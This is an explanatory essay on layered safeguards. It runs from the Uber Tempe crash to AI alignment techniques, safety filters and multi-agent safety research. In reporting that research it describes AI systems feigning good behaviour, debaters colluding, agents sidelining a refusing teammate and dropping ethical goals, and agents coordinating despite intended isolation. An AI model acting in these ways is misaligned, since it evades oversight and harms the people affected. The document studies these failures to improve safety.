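The system tracked the woman for more than five seconds without identifying that she was crossing the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous locations and treated her as a new object, even though she had been walking across several lanes. It also didn't predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained to handle it.

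Uber deliberately made the system wait one second before acting if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and it expected the operator to brake if the danger was real. The system didn't alert her when the delay began. If it could no longer prevent the crash when the delay ended, it sounded the alert and slowed gently, because Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

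The delay and Uber's limit on how quickly braking force could build up each made the other more dangerous. The recorded speeds imply that the car had about 22 metres left when the delay began. Stopping from 43 mph at 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres, so the system couldn't have stopped in time within its own limits. It also needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking force because of the build-up limit. By a rough calculation, braking without the delay would have lowered the impact speed only from 39 mph to between 30 and 35, or to a little over 20 mph with the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash.

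### What each safeguard assumed

| Safeguard | Assumption about the others | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects people and predicts their path | The operator will notice what it gets wrong | No, she was looking down |
| One-second delay before hard braking | The operator is watching and can brake within that second | No, she looked up about when the delay began |
| Volvo's automatic braking, switched off | Uber's system and the operator can replace it | No, neither braked before the impact |
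| Operator | Training and supervision will keep her attentive | No, supervisors rarely checked |
| Second operator, removed in late 2017 | A tablet lets one person do both jobs | Only for taking notes |
| Camera facing the operator | Someone will watch the video or report a colleague | No, Uber had no record of reviewing hers |

Volvo's own system could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and each might misread the other's signals. The brakes also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

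Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, about the Uber car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the scene with a crash dummy and found that a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

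Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It removed the second person after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. The NTSB points out that a second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. The change probably weakened the camera as a safeguard too, because Uber usually reviewed video only after someone reported a possible violation, and the operator no longer had a colleague in the car who could report her.

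The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice the woman and start reacting. Once the operator looked up, she had about a second to intervene, far less time than the social workers, who could override a risk score during a meeting.

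### The Board's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It named three contributing failures by Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision, and too little protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

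Uber's test division had over 1,000 employees but no safety department, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. The company required drug tests before employment and after crashes but did not test this operator either time. Investigators found no evidence that drugs or fatigue had affected her, but they treated the missing tests as a sign that Uber applied its own rules loosely.

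Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It had made these changes:

- Volvo's warning and braking stay on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency, and the companies agreed which system takes priority when both try to brake.
- The driving system no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes even when it can only make a crash less severe.
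- The system keeps an object's past positions when its classification changes, and it allows for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
- Each car has two operators again. A camera system sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.
- A separate safety department, led by people with long experience in the field, oversees training and operations.

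In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also reported that removing the delay hadn't caused more false alarms. But the company was testing at 25 mph, while the delay had been meant for cars travelling at up to 45 mph.

The NTSB recommended that the federal road safety regulator require developers to submit safety assessments, and that it evaluate those assessments. Only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, although 62 had permission to test in California alone. The NTSB also wanted Arizona to approve a developer's plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests.

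### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose a car's software and its operator each fail in one emergency out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 emergencies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent.

Now suppose a tenth of the software's failures also disable the operator, perhaps because the car starts to swerve too fast for anyone to correct. In the other nine tenths, she still fails once in 100. The chance that both fail is then

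0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109

or about once in 900 emergencies. Making the operator ten times as reliable in those other cases improves this only to about once in 990, because nearly all the joint failures come from the shared cause. Halving the shared part, from a tenth to a twentieth, improves it to about once in 1,700.

The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone before the system detected anyone, so the software's mistake didn't distract her. The dependence was of a different kind, because software that rarely fails can make its operator less attentive. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. Suppose better software fails in one emergency out of 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, but the operator now misses half of its failures instead of 5%. In both cases the software and the operator fail together once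 in 20,000 emergencies, so the tenfold improvement in the software hasn't made these joint failures any rarer.

Uber could have measured how well the operator worked as a backup, because the camera was already recording her. If her glances at her phone were unrelated to hazards on the road, she would have been looking down when about one hazard in three appeared. A few hours of video would have shown that she was a much weaker backup than the company assumed.

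### Accidents without a broken part

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can arise from the way parts interact, even if every part meets its specification. Her method, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), starts from the losses to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazardous states that can lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each action, including managers and regulators as well as machines, and what information each controller receives. The analyst searches the diagram for paths to a hazard and either redesigns the system to remove them or adds controls.

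In the Tempe case, one hazard is a car heading towards a person while nobody brakes. The diagram would show that the delay left braking entirely to the operator for one second, that she got no signal when that second began, and that the system had no information about whether she was watching the road. An analyst could have found this gap before the crash without knowing how often the software misclassified pedestrians.

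Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model distinguishes between two categories.) They argue that developers too often treat a model's good test scores as evidence that the whole system is safe. In one of their examples, the 737 MAX, Boeing told regulators that a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the subsystem differed in the new aircraft in ways that Boeing hadn't explained to pilots, and two fatal crashes followed.

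The Tempe crash fits less well with the theory that accidents can happen without any failures. The delay, the gentle slowdown and the deactivation of Volvo's system all worked as designed, and the driving system reported no faults. But the software misclassified a pedestrian, and the operator broke the company's rule against using a phone. The crash is better evidence that a design can turn ordinary failures into a death than it is for the theory.

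Kroll and colleagues also object to how much blame fell on the operator, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide. They call her a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure. She deserves some of the blame, because she chose to stream a show while responsible for a moving car. But between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent video checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Dismissing or retraining them individually didn't protect the public from the next operator who broke it.

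There is also a good case for making individual parts more reliable. Better path prediction, Volvo's braking or an attentive operator would each probably have prevented this death or made the crash much less severe. More reliable parts help even when failures share a cause. In the earlier calculation, halving the software's failure rate also halves the rate of joint failures if the operator stays equally attentive. Kroll and colleagues agree that testing components is necessary, though not sufficient. Their stronger claim, that a system which causes harm is unsafe however well it performs, is little help in choosing between a car that misses one pedestrian in 100 and one that misses one in 10,000.

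Adding safeguards doesn't always make a system safer, because they can interfere with each other, as Uber's and Volvo's radars might have done. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that extra controls could increase risk by making a system more complex. Leveson replies that a control helps if engineers derive it from a model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. Uber's later work with Volvo supports her view, since the two braking systems could run together once the companies had decided how they should interact.

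Leveson is more sceptical about calculating probabilities, because she thinks nobody can know them well enough for complex systems. Her warning is sensible for rare combinations of failures, but some of the relevant rates, such as how often operators look away, are easy to measure. Kroll and colleagues say it remains an open question how well STAMP works for AI systems, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written procedures. They also warn that people may mistake a completed analysis for proof that the system is safe.

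### Do AI safety techniques fail together?

AI companies also rely on several imperfect safeguards at once. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%, so nine of them add no protection.

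They compared seven ways of training AI systems to behave safely against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into current practice:

- training on people's ratings of a model's answers;
- training on another model's ratings;
- training a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor.

All three techniques are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a model that learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Two others, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. This may expose deception, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on debaters being honest, but an already deceptive model might evade it. Both could fail if a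 model's good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Dung and Mai based these judgments mostly on reasoning and call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent about parts of two other techniques. Techniques that share a weakness may not always fail in the same cases, so the analysis shows where to look for joint failures but not how often they would happen. Nobody yet knows whether debate and representation engineering would work together in a leading model.

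Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures in simpler safeguards. The safeguards were filters that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent carries them out. One filter used 174 fixed text patterns, and the others used language models as judges. The test included 560 actions that the filters should block.

| Pair of filters | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
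|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

One of the models missed 59 dangerous actions. The second model missed 29 of those 59, while the rules missed only 7. The models probably failed together partly because some actions are hard for any model to judge, but Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap this explains. The result for the rules is encouraging, but seven cases are too few to prove that the rules fail independently of the models. Nobody tried to design actions that would get past both filters, as a real attacker would. Even if the rules do fail independently, they aren't much help when they fail often, and they missed 53% of one set of actions, mostly involving cloud services they weren't written for.

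*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of defences against prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, found that testing one filter at a time was a poor guide to its value. An extra set of rules cut the rule filter's own miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that groups of three models had missed. Estimates from separate tests also made the combined defence look better than it was. The problem may grow as models improve, because more capable models make more similar errors, according to evidence cited in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers AI models that write, defend and test the same software.

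One of Yang's judges often referred dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if a referral counts as a catch, the best result of any filter, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The right figure depends on whether an attentive person reviews the referrals, and Yang had no data on that.

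## AI agents that are safe alone and unsafe together

In the Tempe crash, the software misclassified a pedestrian and the operator looked away, so at least two parts failed. AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a database, can do harm together even when each one behaves exactly as it did in testing. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) builds on a theorem from an earlier paper by the same author, which shows that agents that are safe alone can form an unsafe group. The proof needs only two agents and three capabilities. The theorem doesn't show how often groups of safe agents are unsafe. Decades ago, computer scientists worked out when safety guarantees do combine.

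### Two agents and three capabilities

Suppose a company has one agent that can read customer records but can't send anything out, and another that can email outside addresses but has no access to the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they can if the first passes a record to the second.

Spera describes such cases with capabilities and rules. A capability is something an agent has or can do, and a rule lists the capabilities that together produce another one. A forbidden goal is a capability that the agents must never reach. The example has three capabilities:

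- r, reading customer records;
- e, sending email to outside addresses;
- f, leaking customer records, which is the forbidden goal.

Its only rule is that r and e together produce f. A group's closure is the set of all capabilities it can reach. This set contains the capabilities the group starts with and everything added by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions are all met, until nothing new appears. A group is safe if its closure doesn't contain f.

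| Capabilities at the start | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| r | r | Yes |
| e | e | Yes |
| r and e | r, e and f | No |

The table is a complete proof because it shows two safe sets of capabilities whose union is unsafe. Testing every pair of agents wouldn't solve the problem in general. If a rule requires ten capabilities and ten agents hold one each, any nine of the agents are safe together, but all ten are unsafe.

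### Why arrows between pairs aren't enough

A simpler diagram, in which an arrow from capability x to capability y means that x alone is enough to obtain y, can't represent the example. An arrow from r to f would wrongly show the first agent as dangerous alone, and an arrow from e to f would do the same for the second. With neither arrow, the diagram would wrongly show the two agents as safe together.

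Choosing different arrows does not help. If a group can reach f by following arrows, the path starts from a single capability held by some agent in the group, and that agent could have reached f alone. In this kind of diagram, agents that are safe alone are therefore always safe together, so an auditor cannot use it to find agents that are unsafe only in combination.

Arrows do work if each point in the diagram stands for a *set* of capabilities, since one arrow can then lead from "r and e" to "r, e and f". But with 30 capabilities, the diagram would need more than a billion points. Spera instead keeps the rules with several conditions and shows that they are equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a language for querying databases, so existing database algorithms can be used to check agents.

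### What the checks cost

The basic check pools the agents' capabilities and computes the closure. A program counts each rule's unmet conditions and lowers the count whenever a new capability meets one. When the count reaches zero, the program adds the rule's result to the pool. This takes roughly n + m × k steps for n capabilities and m rules with at most k conditions each. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four conditions, that is about 21,000 steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

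Spera also proposes listing all the minimal dangerous combinations in advance, meaning those that become safe if you remove any one capability. A group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these combinations. According to Spera, even deciding whether a given combination belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast way to do it. That can't be right unless P equals NP, because you can decide quickly by computing the closure of the full combination and then computing it again with each capability removed in turn. A combination of ten capabilities needs eleven of these computations.

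The list can be enormous. If a forbidden goal needs 20 ingredients and each has two interchangeable sources, there are more than a million minimal combinations of sources. The basic check takes only thousands of steps, so a company would often do better to run it again for each group.

A third check shows an auditor what a group has gained by combining, which single additions would safely unlock something new, and which additions would expand its abilities most. This requires about one closure per capability, or 21 million steps in the example above. Spera's Datalog version can update the results after a small change without starting again. But the check covers only single additions, so it can miss a capability that needs two things the group still lacks.

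Before a company can use these checks, someone has to write down the rules, which is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. If the rule that joins records to email is missing, the check will pass the two agents as safe.

### How far the theorem reaches

Spera concludes that a system that relies only on guarantees about its components is incomplete, however carefully those components are built. This is true when the guarantee is that an agent can't reach a forbidden goal alone, but other guarantees about single agents also hold for the group.

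For example, a company can draw up a list of permitted capabilities that contains no forbidden goal, and check that no rule leads from capabilities on the list to one outside it. If every agent has only capabilities on the list, then all the capabilities they hold or can reach together are also on it. The company could permit all agents to read records and ban them all from sending outside email. It can then easily check each agent separately, but no agent can write to customers. As with the two hospital departments that get 2 grams of paracetamol each, the limits on the parts work because someone set them with the whole in mind.

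The theorem also doesn't show how common unsafe combinations are. Suppose 20 agents hold one capability each, and a single pair of capabilities is dangerous. Then only 1 of the 190 possible pairs of agents is unsafe, but about 24% of groups of ten contain the dangerous pair, and the full group of 20 must contain it. A company with hundreds of agents therefore has much more reason to worry about this than a company with two.

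Spera examined 900 recorded runs of tool-using agents and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. But such steps are mostly what makes agents useful. For example, booking a flight may need both a passport number and a payment card.

Combining agents doesn't always add much. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites results from Anthropic suggesting that coordinated groups find about as many software flaws as independent agents that process the same amount of text. Anderson thinks coordination helps more in real attacks, which is plausible because an attack may need several flaws at once, while an agent can find a flaw in one piece of code without help.

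### Promises that depend on other promises

A ban on outside email is a blunt solution. Assume-guarantee reasoning allows a component to promise something only on condition that its surroundings behave. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, a paper from 2013, *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013)

 writes such a promise as

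⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩

This means that any system which contains component M and satisfies assumption A also satisfies guarantee G. The simplest rule for two components is:

If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy G.

The word "true" means that the guarantee for M₂ doesn't depend on any assumptions. Suppose the email agent is guaranteed never to send out customer records as long as every file containing them is labeled "confidential". The records agent is guaranteed to label every such file, whatever the email agent does. If both guarantees hold and the email agent gets files only from the records agent, the pair can't leak a record, and the company keeps both capabilities.

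The rule doesn't cover promises that depend on each other, which are common because components are part of each other's surroundings. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) illustrates the problem using two tiny programs. The variables c and d both start at 0. One program repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d.

| First program's promise | Second program's promise | Does each program keep its promise? | Do both guarantees hold for the pair? |
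|---|---|---|---|
| c is always 0 if d is always 0 | d is always 0 if c is always 0 | Yes | Yes |
| c eventually becomes 1 if d does | d eventually becomes 1 if c does | Yes | No, both stay at 0 |

"Always 0" can only fail at a particular moment, when one program changes its variable first. That program would break its promise, because the other variable would still be 0. "Eventually 1" has no such moment of failure, so both programs can wait for each other forever without breaking their promises.

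Abadi and Lamport therefore require a component's guarantee to hold at least one step longer than its assumption about its surroundings. If the assumption holds through step n, the guarantee must hold through step n + 1. Suppose step k is the first at which any guarantee fails. All the guarantees held through step k − 1, so all the assumptions they support did too. Every guarantee must then hold through step k, which is a contradiction.

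For a system that assumes nothing about the outside world, and for properties that can only fail at a particular moment, their Composition Theorem amounts to this:

Suppose each component i keeps its guarantee Mᵢ for one step longer than its assumption Eᵢ holds. If the guarantees M₁, …, Mₙ together imply every assumption E₁, …, Eₙ, then all the guarantees hold.

Writing a proof can expose an unstated assumption. Abadi and Lamport expected that joining two queues, which store values and pass them on in order, would produce one longer queue. With their style of description, they could prove this only by adding the assumption that different components never change their outputs at the same instant.

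### Tasks that belong to nobody

If two agents each report a leak only after the other has reported it, neither will report it, just as neither program outputs a 1 when each waits for the other's. Something similar seems to happen in teams of language models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on the ethical ones.

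In the ten consulting tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap came from refusals. Single agents refused more often, whereas when an agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on without it. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was still 2.27 points. Shen and colleagues claim only that realistic cases of this kind exist. The tasks can't support a broader claim because they were chosen for their ethical tension.

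In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tried to remove it. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which of 100 test patients to treat for sepsis. Of these patients, 28 had sepsis. The agents had to aim to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a perfect program could treat only 14 patients within the budget, and the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

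Teams of one manager and eight coders caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent did, but the gap varied by model. It was about 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. A team's behaviour on one task therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

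Coders in a team were less likely to test the finished program and, when they saw harm, less likely to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. (The language model that labelled these behaviours knew how each run had ended, which may have made the explanation look neater than it is.)

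Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to about the level of single agents on the sepsis task. It also worked well on the news task, except that Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind. Specifying one component's job better can make a large difference, but whoever writes the specification has to know what the whole system must do.

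### Which assumptions can be written down

The easiest promises to write for a language model are about its actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds.

The agent guarantees that refunds stay within the authorised limit, provided that another service supplies valid information about that limit. Ordinary software can check each refund and block any that exceed the limit, so this guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

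Contracts are much harder to write for properties such as "the agent will notice a suspicious request" or "the summary won't mislead its reader", because nobody can list all the suspicious requests and the same model may answer the same request differently on two occasions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls contracts for agents with such variable outputs an open challenge. Researchers have made more progress with narrower properties. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets each learning agent rely on the others to meet their obligations, as in Abadi and Lamport's circular case, but restricts those obligations to safety properties.

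A company could settle for guarantees that usually hold. Suppose each of ten components has a guarantee that fails in at most 1 of 1,000 cases when its assumptions hold. Then no more than 1 of 100 cases will have any failure. Unlike the earlier calculation for backups, this limit applies even if the failures are related. But the company has to measure each failure rate on the cases the component receives in use. If another agent starts writing the requests, the old rate may no longer apply.

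The same goes for a human reviewer. Software can check that she opened the file, recorded a decision before seeing the score and handled no more than 40 cases that day, but it can't check whether she would notice a mistake. An employer can estimate how often she would by planting files with known errors, but even if she catches 90 of 100, that rate could fall when her workload rises. Uber's one-second delay relied on a similar assumption that its operator would notice a problem.

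Designers can precisely state the assumption that agents are isolated. The records agent and the email agent can't leak anything together if no information passes between them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) uses isolation to extend proofs about reference runs to any agent, and leaves shared resources to more general forms of composition. But isolation depends on the computers and networks around the agents, so testing each agent alone can't establish it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated and achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, although the company had meant to isolate them from one another.

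A company that records which guarantees rely on isolation can at least tell which ones to withdraw when isolation fails. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes the same procedure for a payment provider that changes its access policy, which is to follow the links from the changed condition to every contract whose proof uses it.
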